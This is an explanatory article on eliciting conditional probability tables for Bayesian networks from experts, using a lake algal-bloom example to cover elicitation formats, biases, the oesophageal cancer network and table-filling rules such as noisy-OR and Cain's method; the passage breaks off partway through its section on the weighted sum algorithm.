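# Eliciting conditional probability tables from experts, and handling assessments that do not fit

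## What a conditional probability table asks of an expert

A Bayesian network models several uncertain quantities and how they depend on one another. It consists of a diagram, in which arrows connect the variables without forming a loop, and a set of probabilities that give the strength of each dependence. Given observations of a few variables, software can compute the updated probability of each state of the others. *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks* (Rohmer, 2020) lists ecology, finance, marine safety and nuclear power among the fields that use such models.

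Where an arrow runs from one variable to another, the first is the parent and the second is the child. Each variable has a conditional probability table (CPT), with one row for each combination of its parents' states. The row gives the probability of each of the variable's own states under that combination. Rohmer illustrates this with a small cancer network in which a coma has two parents, a brain tumour and raised serum calcium. The probability of a coma when both are present is 0.80. The table needs three more probabilities, for the tumour alone, raised calcium alone and neither. A variable without parents has a single row of overall probabilities.

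### A small example

Suppose an algal bloom in a lake depends on three conditions: warm water (W), high nutrients (N) and still water (S). In any summer, each condition is either present or absent, and so is the bloom. An ecologist who knows the lake supplies the probabilities in the second column below. The other two columns are calculated from these.

| Conditions that hold | Probability of a bloom | Odds | Log-odds |
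|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.02 | 1 to 49 | −3.89 |
| W | 0.08 | 2 to 23 | −2.44 |
| N | 0.10 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| S | 0.05 | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| W and N | 0.30 | 3 to 7 | −0.85 |
| W and S | 0.15 | 3 to 17 | −1.73 |
| N and S | 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| W, N and S | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.00 |

The full table has sixteen entries, because each of its eight rows gives the probability of a bloom and the probability of no bloom. The two add up to 1, so the ecologist needs to supply only eight entries, one per row.

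The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 have log-odds of 1.39 and −1.39. The log-odds scale stretches differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. A change from 0.02 to 0.08 multiplies the odds by more than four and adds 1.45 to the log-odds, while a change from 0.50 to 0.56, also six percentage points, adds only 0.24. Log-odds are useful for comparing an expert's probability with a model's, because a bloom every 50 summers and a bloom every 12 or 13 are very different claims about a lake, even though the probabilities, 0.02 and 0.08, look close.

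Any log-odds value x converts back into a probability between 0 and 1 through p = 1/(1 + e^−x), so a formula that adds up the effects of several parents on this scale cannot produce an impossible probability. But 0 and 1 have no finite log-odds, so an analyst has to ask an expert who answers "never" how rare the event is. In *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, Renooij (2001) suggests that odds or log-odds may also suit experts when events are rare, because these scales avoid very small numbers.

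### What one row means

The second row of the lake's table is easy to misread. Its 0.08 is the probability of a bloom when the water is warm, the nutrients are low and the water is moving, not the probability of a bloom in warm water generally. If all eight combinations were equally common, the general probability would be the average of the four warm-water rows, about 0.26. An ecologist asked "How likely is a bloom if the water is warm?" could reasonably answer 0.26, and the analyst would then enter a number about three times too high.

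*Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) describes a similar mistake. Experts can give the probability of throat cancer for a smoker, but for a non-smoker most tend to give the overall probability of the cancer, ignoring the information that the person does not smoke. In a CPT, the absence of a condition is always informative.

The states need definitions as well. If one ecologist takes "warm" to start at 20 °C and another at 25 °C, they are filling in different tables. In *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2025) include in their checklist a dictionary that defines each variable, how it is measured and any cut points between its states. They note that experts from different fields sometimes use the same word for some time before realising they mean different things by it.

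### How the tables grow

The number of rows in a table is the product of the numbers of states of the parents. Multiplying the rows by the number of states of the child gives the number of entries. One entry in each row follows from the others, so the count of numbers that someone must supply is a little lower. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, write it as

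N = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ) × (s_c − 1),

where s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of states of the n parents and s_c is the number of states of the child.

If a child and its three parents each have three states, the table has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rows and 81 entries. The expert must supply 54 of them, since each row sums to 1. A fourth three-state parent raises this to 81 rows and 243 entries, 162 of which the expert must supply. Each new parent multiplies the number of rows by its number of states, whereas a new state of the child only adds a column.

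Real tables reach this size quickly. In *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, Das (2004) considers a child whose three parents have five states each, so an analyst has to ask the same question 125 times. Das adds that experts have limited time and are rarely keen to go through a long list, even if each item takes little effort. Renooij advises against sessions of more than an hour, and at one minute a row the 81-row table would take 81 minutes.

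Some teams respond by making the variables coarser. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) describes a network for the abundance of pollinators in the UK. Its table for honey bees has the same shape as the lake's, with three two-state parents (disease pressure, weather and environment) and sixteen entries. Ten experts gave a best estimate and a credible interval for each value, over two rounds. The modellers had wanted parents with more than two states, but used two so that the experts could finish in time. The other common response is to use a filling rule, a formula with few parameters that generates a whole table from a few assessments.

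Each added parent also makes the individual questions harder, because it narrows the situation the expert has to picture. Renooij's example, from a network for oesophageal cancer, is the probability that a patient can swallow only liquid food, given a tumour that is polypoid, circular and longer than 10 cm. The disease is uncommon in the Netherlands, and the two specialists on the project often found it impossible to imagine a hundred patients with the same characteristics.

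### Why the numbers come from experts

An analyst with enough records would not need an expert. For each row, the analyst could calculate the share of cases in which the child was in each state. If the lake has 40 summers of records, however, each of the eight rows has an average of only five. If the true probability of a bloom in the first row is 0.02, there is a 90% chance that five summers will show no bloom, and the estimate will then be zero. A row with no records has no estimate, and Rohmer points out that such gaps are not unusual in the diagnosis of rare diseases, accident prevention and reliability analysis.

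Drury and colleagues explain that a usable dataset must also record a variable together with all its parents, under definitions that match the model's. Few fields have data comparable to those behind their test case, a cardiovascular network based on 205,087 records from health assessments of Spanish workers. The network's developers reported no clear problems with data availability.

Published research often cannot fill the gaps in a table, because its figures tend to condition on the wrong variable. Druzdzel and van der Gaag (1995), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, give the example of a four-variable network for HIV infection. The network needs the probability of infection for each combination of needle sharing, sexual intercourse and condom use. The available statistics give the prevalence of HIV in the population and the share of infected people who had shared needles,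 which is the probability of needle sharing given infection, not of infection given needle sharing. They also note that medical papers often report how common a symptom is among people with a disease but usually omit how common it is among people without the disease. Monti and Carenini (2000), in *Dealing with the Expert Inconsistency in Probability Elicitation*, found that the medical literature on chronic headaches was sufficient for drawing the arrows of their network but not for the numbers. They had no data, so they relied on one expert.

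Modellers often use expert judgment to fill in conditional probability tables. Drury and colleagues cite a review of environmental risk models in which 69 models gave a source for their numbers. Of these, 18 used expert judgment without learning any numbers from data, and 41 combined the two. Among 44 models of ecosystem services, 13 used expert judgment without learning from data, 23 combined the two, and 8 used data alone. A single network can also mix the methods. *Predicting the causative pathogen among children with pneumonia* used data where there was enough, and experts alone for variables that nobody could record, such as a child's susceptibility to severe illness. For some of the remaining variables, it started with the experts' table, gave it the weight of one data point, and updated it with the available records.

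Readers of such models often cannot tell how good the expert input was. *Bayesian Networks in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Kaikkonen et al., 2020) reviewed 72 networks and found that outside experts had helped judge the probabilities in more than half of the studies. Information on who the experts were, or how the modellers had chosen them, was often missing.

### Local and holistic judgments

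Each of the ecologist's eight numbers is a local judgment: an assessment of a single entry or row of one table. The ecologist could also say directly how often the lake has a bloom, over all summers and all conditions. That would be a holistic judgment, because the network would otherwise compute the same quantity from many local ones. The computation weights each row by how often its conditions occur:

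P(bloom) = Σ P(row) × P(bloom | row).

If the eight combinations of conditions were equally common, the lake's overall probability of a summer bloom would be 0.25. An ecologist who remembers blooms in about half of all summers would have reason to recheck the table, the assumed frequencies of the conditions, or that memory.

The case for building a network from local judgments is that people seem to judge the parts better than the whole. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, gave graduate business students 32 general knowledge questions. The students stated some probabilities directly, and the experimenters calculated others from conditional probabilities the students supplied. The calculated probabilities were more accurate, and more stable when the students repeated the questionnaire. However, general knowledge questions are very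 different from the 81-row table a specialist has to fill in. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived how the random error of a calculated probability depends on the characteristics of its component assessments, so the benefit of decomposition depends on them too.

The probability an expert gives directly often disagrees with the one calculated from the expert's other answers. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people about three possible events, such as Theresa May calling an election within 30 days. Participants first gave the probability of the action. They then gave the lowest chance of success at which the public figure would act, and their estimate of the figure's actual chance of success. If the actual chance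 is above the minimum, the action should be more likely than not. About 30% of the direct answers were on the wrong side of 50%, and nearly 64% of the participants were inconsistent at least once. Some of this inconsistency may come from the test's assumption that public figures act when their chance of success is high enough. Similarly, when an expert's holistic judgment differs from the probability calculated by the network, the error could be in that judgment, in the judgments used to fill in the CPT, or in the network's structure.

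### Coherence and calibration

A set of probabilities is coherent if it agrees with the laws of probability. A row that adds up to 1.1 is incoherent, and Renooij recommends checking the sums during the session. No law of probability connects one row with another, so any eight numbers between 0 and 1 would make a coherent table for the lake. Other contradictions are possible only if the analyst asks for more than the minimum, such as the overall frequency of blooms in addition to the rows and the frequencies of the conditions.

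Monti and Carenini make the same point about a method in which the expert compares events in pairs and states how much more likely one is than the other. Seven comparisons are enough to link eight events, but those seven answers cannot contradict each other. To measure the expert's inconsistency, they therefore asked for every pair, or 28 comparisons for eight events.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies later observed. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the standard definition, under which about 30% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 30% happen in the long run. *How generalizable is good judgment* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) similarly distinguishes coherence from what it calls correspondence, or agreement with the truth.

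Coherence and calibration do not guarantee each other. If the ecologist's table were perfectly calibrated, halving every number in it would ruin the calibration but leave the table just as coherent. A calibrated table can also be useless. In a lake that has a bloom one summer in four, an expert who wrote 0.25 in every row would be well calibrated but would not help anyone decide what to do about the nutrients. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated, but that expectation is based on the forecaster's own beliefs, which can be wrong.

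One of the ecologist's eight entries will turn out to be faulty. A coherence check on the table cannot find it, since any eight probabilities would pass. Finding it from records would take a very long time, because even a century of observation would give only about a dozen summers for each row if the combinations were equally common. Anyone who has to build or judge such a table therefore needs to know how an analyst can get these numbers from an expert, particularly when the table is too large to fill in row by row, and what to do when some of the numbers do not fit with the others.

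## Asking for a single probability

An ecologist's probability for a row of the bloom table depends partly on how the analyst asks for it. The quickest way is to ask for the probability directly, either as a figure or as a mark on a line from 0 to 100%. Renooij reports that experts dislike writing figures, which suggest more accuracy than they feel they can give, and prefer to mark a line. But small probabilities are hard to distinguish on a line, since 0.01 and 0.001 are less than a millimetre apart when the line is 10 cm long. People also tend to favour the middle of the line.

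Software can replace the line with a chart. Wang and Druzdzel (2013), in *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables*, tested a pie chart and a bar graph whose parts the user resizes by dragging. The bar graph was 11% more accurate and 41% faster than typing numbers. It also did better than the pie chart, probably because people judge lengths more accurately than angles. Neither chart works for very small probabilities, since a screen cannot show the difference between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

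### Frequencies and bets

An analyst can instead ask how many of 100 summers with these conditions would have a bloom. Counting prevents some errors. In an experiment that Renooij describes, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student. Most think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. When researchers ask how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description, most correctly give the smaller number for feminist bank tellers. Experts who count cases are also more likely to notice when their answers for one row add up to more than 100. The format does not work when the expert cannot picture 100 cases.

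Bets avoid asking for a number at all. Suppose a ticket pays $10,000 if the lake has a bloom and $1 if it does not. The analyst offers a sure sum instead, and changes it until the ecologist does not mind which to take. If that happens at x dollars, the probability p follows from

x = 10,000p + 1 × (1 − p).

A sum of $3,000 gives a probability of about 0.30. But the answer also depends on the ecologist's attitude to risk. A cautious ecologist who believes the probability is 0.30 might settle for $2,000, and the analyst would record 0.20.

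An equivalent lottery largely removes this problem. The ecologist chooses between two tickets with the same two prizes. One pays the better prize if there is a bloom, and the other pays it with a probability that the analyst adjusts until the ecologist is indifferent between the tickets. That probability must then equal the ecologist's probability of a bloom, however much the prizes are worth to the ecologist. A probability wheel uses the same idea without prizes. The expert says whether a bloom is more or less likely than a spinning pointer stopping in the red part of the wheel, and the analyst resizes that part until the two seem equally likely.

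All of these methods need several choices for each probability, which makes them impractical for large tables. A bet on a single row is also awkward to describe, because it must be called off in any summer when the row's conditions do not hold. Renooij knew of no systematic comparison of the methods for Bayesian networks, and noted that some researchers doubted whether the slower ones were more accurate.

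### Words and ranges

Many experts would rather say "unlikely" than "15%", but people understand such words differently. Renooij and Witteman (1999), in *Talking probabilities*, cite research in which a "low" probability of infection and a "low" risk of death meant different things to people. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, notes that the same variability is well documented outside medicine. In an experiment with 1,202 participants, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that people understood probabilities as intended more often when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. However, *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) points out that numbers can suggest a precision that the speaker does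 not have.

An expert can express this lack of precision by giving a range. For a row of a CPT, the range is for the proportion of summers that would have a bloom, over a long series of summers with these conditions. "Outside-in" questioning starts with the extremes and works towards the middle, because an expert who states a best estimate first tends to stay too close to it and give too narrow a range. In the four-point order, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best estimate, and finally their confidence that the true value lies within the range.

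Since experts choose different levels of confidence, the analyst usually rescales their ranges to a common level. Suppose that for warm water and high nutrients the ecologist gives a range of 0.20 to 0.45, with 60% confidence, and a best estimate of 0.30. To get an approximate 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 0.30 − 0.10 × 80/60 = 0.17, and the upper end becomes 0.30 + 0.15 × 80/60 = 0.50. This is only a rule of thumb, and it can give values below 0 or above 1, which the analyst must replace with 0 or 1.

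The CPT still holds a single number, usually the best estimate. The analyst can see from the range which entries the expert is least sure of, but the expert has to give four answers per entry instead of one.

### The oesophagus network

The best-documented attempt to elicit a large number of probabilities comes from the Netherlands Cancer Institute. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) describes a network meant to help doctors choose a treatment for oesophageal cancer. The full network has more than 70 variables and 4,000 probabilities. The part that determines the stage of the cancer has about 40 variables and needed about 1,000 probabilities, all of which had to come from two oncologists who had little experience of expressing their knowledge as probabilities.

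The team spent over a year, on and off, trying standard methods without success. They began with a horizontal line marked 0, 50 and 100, and asked the oncologists to mark all the probabilities in a row on it. The oncologists said it gave them "very little to go by", and they tended to space their marks neatly and evenly. The questions were in mathematical notation, and the oncologists kept confusing the two sides of the bar that separates an event from its conditions. Asking for frequencies failed because the disease is so rare. The oncologists found the lotteries hard to imagine and sometimes unethical, since a prize could depend on a patient having a large tumour, and each lottery took a long time.

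The team then designed a new format in which the oncologists read a short description of a patient, for example one with a polypoid tumour shorter than 5 cm, and judged how likely it was that the tumour had grown into the muscle layer of the oesophagus but no further. Each probability had its own vertical line beside the text, with numbers on one side and words on the other. The questions for one row were on the same page or on sheets that the oncologists could spread out side by side. They started with the easiest probabilities in the row and divided the remaining probability among the others.

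The two oncologists discussed each question and marked an answer they both accepted. They answered them all in five interviews of about two hours each. Van der Gaag and colleagues report a rate of 150 to 175 probabilities an hour, while *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1999) gives 150 to 200. Ten hours for about 1,000 probabilities is only 100 an hour, so the higher rates presumably leave out some of the interview time. The analysts also spent about ten hours preparing each interview and two to five hours processing the answers.

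Some of the speed came from what the team called trends. The oncologists said, for instance, that patients with ulcerating tumours were "10% worse off" than patients with polypoid tumours of the same length. The team took this to mean that 10% of the patients at each depth of invasion would move to the next depth. If the probabilities of the four depths were 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for polypoid tumours, they would be 0.36, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.12 for ulcerating tumours. The analysts calculated 241 of the final 900 probabilities this way.

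### Where the words on the scale came from

Renooij and Witteman chose the words through four studies, mostly of Dutch students. In the first, 53 people listed the probability expressions they commonly used. They produced 144, but only seven appeared on at least 15 lists. The researchers kept those seven and added "undecided" as a midpoint. In the second study, other participants ranked the eight words. Medical students and social science students ranked them similarly. But when the words appeared in medical sentences, almost half of the participants seemed to rank something else, perhaps how true the sentences were.

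The third study measured the distances between the words. Participants saw all 28 pairs and marked on a 10 cm line how different the two words in each pair were. The researchers used the answers of 78 students to calculate a position for each word on a single dimension. They then set "impossible" to 0 and "certain" to 1 and converted the other positions in proportion.

| Word | Calculated probability | Number on the final scale |
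|---|---|---|
| certain | 1.00 | 100 |
| probable | 0.86 | 85 |
| possible | 0.86 | dropped |
| expected | 0.79 | 75 |
| fifty-fifty | not tested | 50 |
| undecided | 0.38 | dropped |
| uncertain | 0.25 | 25 |
| improbable | 0.16 | 15 |
| impossible | 0.00 | 0 |

"Possible" was too close to "probable". Participants did not read "undecided" as a midpoint, so after the third study the researchers replaced it with "fifty-fifty". They added this term themselves, although later summaries of the work list it among the words that the first participants produced.

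In the fourth study, 123 people made decisions such as whether to prescribe a drug to a patient who might be allergic to it. They saw the probability of an allergy either as a word or as the matching number, and this generally made no difference to their decisions. The exception was "uncertain", which in one situation split decisions very differently from "25%". This happened only when the words were in random order, which supports showing them on an ordered scale.

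The oncologists took "improbable" to mean 5% or less rather than about 15%, because they hardly ever tell a patient that something is impossible and say "improbable" instead. The numbers on the scale prevented this from becoming an error. *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale* (Witteman and Renooij, 2002) explains that the oncologists would call an event improbable, see that 15% was too high, and mark a lower point. With words alone, the analysts might have recorded a probability three times too high.

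Another weakness of the scale is that its lowest label was "(almost) impossible". An expert who marked 0 could have meant "very rare", but the network treats an event with probability 0 as impossible, whatever the evidence. Of the network's 900 probabilities, 412 were exactly 0 or 1. The table for the cancer's stage accounts for 144 of these, since the stage follows by definition from its parents, but the other 268 are more worrying.

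### Results with patients and other users

Van der Gaag and colleagues report that in the network's first test, its most likely stage matched the recorded stage for 94 of 155 patients (61%). In a later test with 156 patients, the stages matched for 51%. The team then corrected errors in the records, including ten wrong stages, and added three variables for diagnostic tests that the network had lacked. The match rose to 85%, but this figure is probably too high because they tested the revised network on the same patients. The improvement came from the corrected records and the new variables, not from better assessments.

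Comparing individual probabilities is more informative about the elicitation. Van der Gaag and colleagues could estimate 368 of the probabilities from the patient records, and for 250 of them (68%) the oncologists' number fell within the 95% confidence interval of the estimate. If all the oncologists' numbers had been right, the share should have been much closer to 95%. But the researchers' method for calculating the intervals is unreliable for small samples. If none of five patients has a symptom, for example, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, and an oncologist's number of 0.05 falls outside it.

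Witteman and Renooij later tested the scale on 107 students, using eight questions with calculable answers, such as the chance that two people in a class of twenty share a birthday. The correct answer is 41%, but the four groups of students gave average answers between 16% and 26%. Students whose scale had both words and numbers found the questions easier and were more certain of their answers than students who had only numbers, but they were no more accurate, and their certainty was unrelated to their accuracy.

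Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007) found similar results with doctors. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, they asked 86 Dutch general practitioners to judge everyday cases using words, numbers or both. The type of scale had no significant effect on the doctors' probabilities or their confidence. Half of the 22 least experienced doctors preferred words, compared with 4 of the 34 who had practised for 19 years or more. The reason to use the combined scale is therefore that it makes the work easier and suits different experts, not that it makes their answers more accurate.

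Even the oncologists' preference for the new method is hard to interpret, because they had become used to probabilities during the failed attempts. Van der Gaag and colleagues acknowledge this and think more training would have prevented some of the earlier problems.

### A question for the bloom table

For the row with high nutrients and still water, the analyst could ask:

> One summer, this lake has high nutrients and still water, but the water is not warm. The definitions sheet gives the cut-off for each condition. You know nothing else about the summer. How likely is it that the lake has a bloom at some point that summer? How likely is it that it has no bloom?

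Each of the two questions would have its own scale with words and numbers.

The question includes the condition that the water is not warm so that the ecologist does not answer for all still, nutrient-rich summers. "You know nothing else" refers to variables that are not parents in the table, such as rainfall or a bloom the year before. The ecologist should let these vary as they usually do in summers of this kind, rather than assume they are normal or favourable.

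Renooij recommends asking about both an event and its complement to reduce overconfidence and overestimation. Reading the answers back in a full sentence, such as "four out of five such summers would have a bloom", also helps the ecologist notice if the numbers are the wrong way round.

Some combinations are hard to imagine even when the wording is clear. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* gives the example of a company with very high morale, very poor training and very incompetent managers. It explains that experts have to change their mental picture of how companies work before they can answer, and that this usually confuses them. The ecologist may have the same difficulty with a summer when the water is still and nutrient-rich but cold, if such water in this lake is nearly always warm. The analyst can first ask whether the ecologist has ever seen such a summer,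 and note the answer beside the probability.

Before asking for any numbers, the analyst can also agree on an ordering. If the ecologist accepts that warm water never makes a bloom less likely, four pairs of rows have to follow that order:

- W must be at least as high as the row with no conditions.
- W and N must be at least as high as N.
- W and S must be at least as high as S.
- W, N and S must be at least as high as N and S.

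The ecologist's table satisfies the first three but not the last, where the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.80. The order does not show which of these numbers is wrong, and the ecologist may have a reason to reject the order itself. If the two questions are next to each other, the ecologist can deal with the conflict straight away.

Training should come before elicitation. Renooij suggests that experts practise first on events whose frequencies the analyst can check, so that they can see their errors, and then on questions from their own field. Experts may worry about giving a "wrong" number. The analysts in the oesophagus project told the oncologists that rough answers would do at first, because a sensitivity analysis would later show which ones needed refining.

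### Anchoring and fatigue

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number already in view and adjust too little. The starting point can be an example the analyst gives, the previous answer or a label on the scale. In the oesophagus network, 20% of the probabilities that the oncologists gave directly, excluding 0 and 1, exactly matched one of the five labels between the ends of the scale. The oncologists said that an extra label at 40% would have helped, yet they gave that answer only seven times. Analysts can reduce anchoring by not suggesting a number and by hiding any values already in the software. Wang and Druzdzel mention that their program starts each new two-state variable at 50% for both states and does not clearly show which numbers the expert has entered. An untouched row can therefore look like a considered answer.

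An expert who fills in a table's rows in order will usually give neighbouring rows probabilities that make sense together. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* warns that rows further apart may not agree, because a bored or tired expert no longer applies the same criteria. Short sessions help, and so does grouping questions that share most of their conditions, since the expert then has less to imagine for each one. The analyst can also repeat an early question near the end. A very different answer suggests that the expert's standards have changed, though a similar one may only mean that the expert remembers the first answer.

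### Experts who resist numbers

Some experts can say which of two events is more likely but not how likely either is. One option is to have them compare every pair of events, as in the headache study, but 100 events would need 4,950 comparisons. Druzdzel and van der Gaag propose a more flexible method that accepts whatever the expert is willing to say, including numbers, ranges, orderings, and statements that one variable makes another more likely.

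Each statement becomes an equation or inequality that the network's probabilities must satisfy. The computer generates many random sets of probabilities for all combinations of the variables and keeps only the sets that satisfy every statement. The remaining sets show how likely different values of a probability are, given what the expert has said. In the HIV example, the statements included that more people have sexual intercourse than share needles, and that between 10% and 25% of infections involve needle sharing. Across the 10,000 sets collected, the probability of infection for someone who shares needles and has intercourse without a condom could still be anything from 0 to 1. Upper and lower limits would therefore have been useless, but some values were much more common than others.

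In the simpler case of the lake, suppose the ecologist will not give a number for high nutrients and still water, but agrees that stillness and warmth never make a bloom less likely. The probability must then be between 0.10, the value for high nutrients alone, and 0.50, the value for all three conditions. If every value in this range is equally likely, the average is 0.30. This average depends on 0.10 and 0.50 being right, and on the assumption of equal likelihood, which comes from the method, not the ecologist.

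The method becomes slow in large networks. Four two-state variables have 16 combinations, while 20 have more than a million, so Druzdzel and van der Gaag divide the network into small groups of related variables. When no set of probabilities can satisfy all of an expert's statements, Druzdzel and van der Gaag suggest showing the expert the conflict and asking them to revise the least reliable statement first. They expect that statement to be a number more often than an ordering, because people tend to be surer of which event is more likely than of exact probabilities.

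## Completing a table from a few assessments

When a table is too large to fill in row by row, an analyst can use a filling rule, which calculates the table from a few assessments. Laitila and Virtanen (2022), in *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks*, compare eleven such rules. For a child and three parents with five states each, the rules need between 3 and 60 inputs instead of 500 probabilities. Every rule saves work by restricting how the parents can combine to affect the child, so the analyst needs to know which kinds of dependence the chosen rule cannot represent.

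### Noisy-OR

Noisy-OR is a rule for a yes/no child whose parents are separate possible causes. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* repeats an example from Judea Pearl, who proposed the rule: either a burglary or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm. A cause that is present does not always produce the effect. *Knowledge representation and diagnostic inference using Bayesian networks in the medical discourse* (2019) explains this by an inhibitor, which sometimes blocks the cause. If the inhibitors act independently, the probability of no effect is the product of the probabilities that each present cause fails:

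P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × Π(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that cause i produces the effect by itself, and the product covers only the causes that are present. The term p₀ is the leak, the probability of the effect when none of the listed causes is present. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013) treats the leak as one more cause, always switched on, that stands for everything the network leaves out.

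For the lake, the leak is 0.02, the probability of a bloom when no condition holds. The other inputs come from the three rows with one condition, but the analyst has to adjust them first, as *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) points out. The ecologist's 0.08 for warm water includes blooms that would have happened anyway. Removing the leak gives 1 − p = (1 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.02) = 0.939 for warm water, so warmth by itself causes a bloom with probability 0.061. The same calculation gives 0.082 for high nutrients and 0.031 for still water. For warm water and high nutrients together, the rule then gives

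1 − 0.98 × 0.939 × 0.918 = 0.155.

The ecologist's own estimate is 0.30, almost twice the noisy-OR result. When probabilities are small, noisy-OR roughly adds the contributions of the causes (0.02 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.16), which is too low if the causes reinforce each other.

Noisy-OR and its extensions fit some real tables well. In *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, a noisy-OR version of a table with three two-state causes was almost identical to the one the expert had filled in, and an extended version closely reproduced another table with 5 numbers instead of 18. Blomaard and colleagues cite a study of three networks in which noisy-MAX, which extends noisy-OR to variables with more than two ordered states, fitted up to half of the tables in two of the networks. They also mention a network for detecting swine fever in which noisy-OR reduced the number of probabilities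 from 470 to 348.

In *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) consider the assumption of independent influences usually too strong for complex systems. They propose dividing the parents into groups, where parents in the same group can interact but the groups still act independently of each other. For the lake, the analyst could group nutrients with still water and leave warmth separate. The ecologist would then assess five rows instead of four.

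### Additive log-odds

A second rule for yes/no variables adds up the effects of the parents on the log-odds scale:

log-odds(bloom) = b₀ + the sum of bᵢ over the conditions that hold.

The four rows with at most one condition again supply all the inputs. The starting value b₀ is −3.89, the log-odds of a bloom when no condition holds. Warm water raises the log-odds to −2.44, so its effect is 1.45, and the effects of high nutrients and still water are 1.69 and 0.95. For warm water and high nutrients together, the log-odds are −3.89 + 1.45 + 1.69 = −0.75, a probability of 0.32.

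| Conditions that hold | Ecologist | Noisy-OR | Additive log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and N | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| W and S | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| N and S | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| W, N and S | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. Warm water multiplies the odds of a bloom by 4.3 and high nutrients by 5.4, so together they multiply them by 23. Conditions can therefore reinforce each other when a bloom is otherwise rare, and the rule comes within 0.05 of the ecologist's numbers in three of the four rows. The exception is high nutrients and still water. The rule cannot show whether the ecologist's 0.80 for that row is a mistake, because the two conditions may have a joint effect that it leaves out.

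Kemp-Benedict (2008), in *Elicitation Techniques for Bayesian Network Models*, gives a version for children with more than two states, called the likelihood method. The expert first describes a "typical" distribution T for the child, which applies when nothing is known about the parents. Each parent state then shifts the distribution:

P(child in state r) ∝ T(r) × b^(a₁(r) + … + aₙ(r)),

where aᵢ(r) is the contribution of parent i's current state to state r, and b is a base that the analyst chooses for convenience. With two child states, this reduces to additive log-odds.

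Suppose the typical probabilities of a low, medium and high crop yield are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. If the base is 2 and low rainfall contributes +1 to a low yield, 0 to a medium one and −1 to a high one, the probabilities become proportional to 0.50, 0.50 and 0.125. Dividing by their sum gives 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11.

The method's inputs mean little to most experts. *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input* (Barons, Mascaro and Hanea, 2021) describes a test in which Hansson and Sjökvist used three rules to try to reproduce the tables of a battery voltage network. The likelihood method came closest to the original tables, ahead of the weighted sum algorithm and another interpolation rule, but it probably required the most technical understanding from the expert.

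### Cain's interpolation factors

Cain's method starts from the best row, in which every parent is in its most favourable state, and the worst row, in which every parent is in its least favourable one. The expert also assesses the rows that differ from the best row in one parent only. For a yes/no child with two-state parents, each of these rows gives an interpolation factor:

fᵢ = (pᵢ − p_worst)/(p_best − p_worst).

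The factor is the share of the distance between the worst and best rows that remains when parent i alone is unfavourable. If several parents are unfavourable, the analyst multiplies their factors:

P = p_worst + (p_best − p_worst) × Π fᵢ.

In the honey bee table, for example, the experts' average probability of good bee abundance was 0.77 in the best row and 0.11 in the worst. When only the first, second or third condition was unfavourable, their averages were 0.27, 0.52 and 0.38, so the factors are 0.24, 0.62 and 0.41. For the row in which the first two conditions are unfavourable, the rule gives 0.11 + 0.66 × 0.24 × 0.62 = 0.21. The experts' average was 0.24. For the other two rows with two unfavourable conditions, the rule gives 0.18 and 0.28, and the experts' averages were 0.14 and 0.33.

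The fit is good, but the experts still had to assess five of the eight rows. Laitila and Virtanen add that the method has no procedure for children with more than three states.

An error in one assessed row also spreads to others. In the lake's table, the row most favourable to a bloom has all three conditions and a probability of 0.50. Without warm water, the probability is 0.80, so the factor is (0.80 − 0.02)/(0.50 − 0.02) = 1.63. A factor above 1 means that the row's probability lies outside the range between the two end rows. If the analyst uses the factor anyway, the rule gives a probability of 0.47 for high nutrients alone, whereas the ecologist said 0.10.

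### The weighted sum algorithm

*Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* proposes a rule that avoids the combinations an expert finds hard to imagine. For each state of each parent, the expert decides which states the other parents would most likely be in at the same time, and assesses the child for that "compatible" combination. The expert also gives each parent a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Any other row is a weighted average of the assessed rows:

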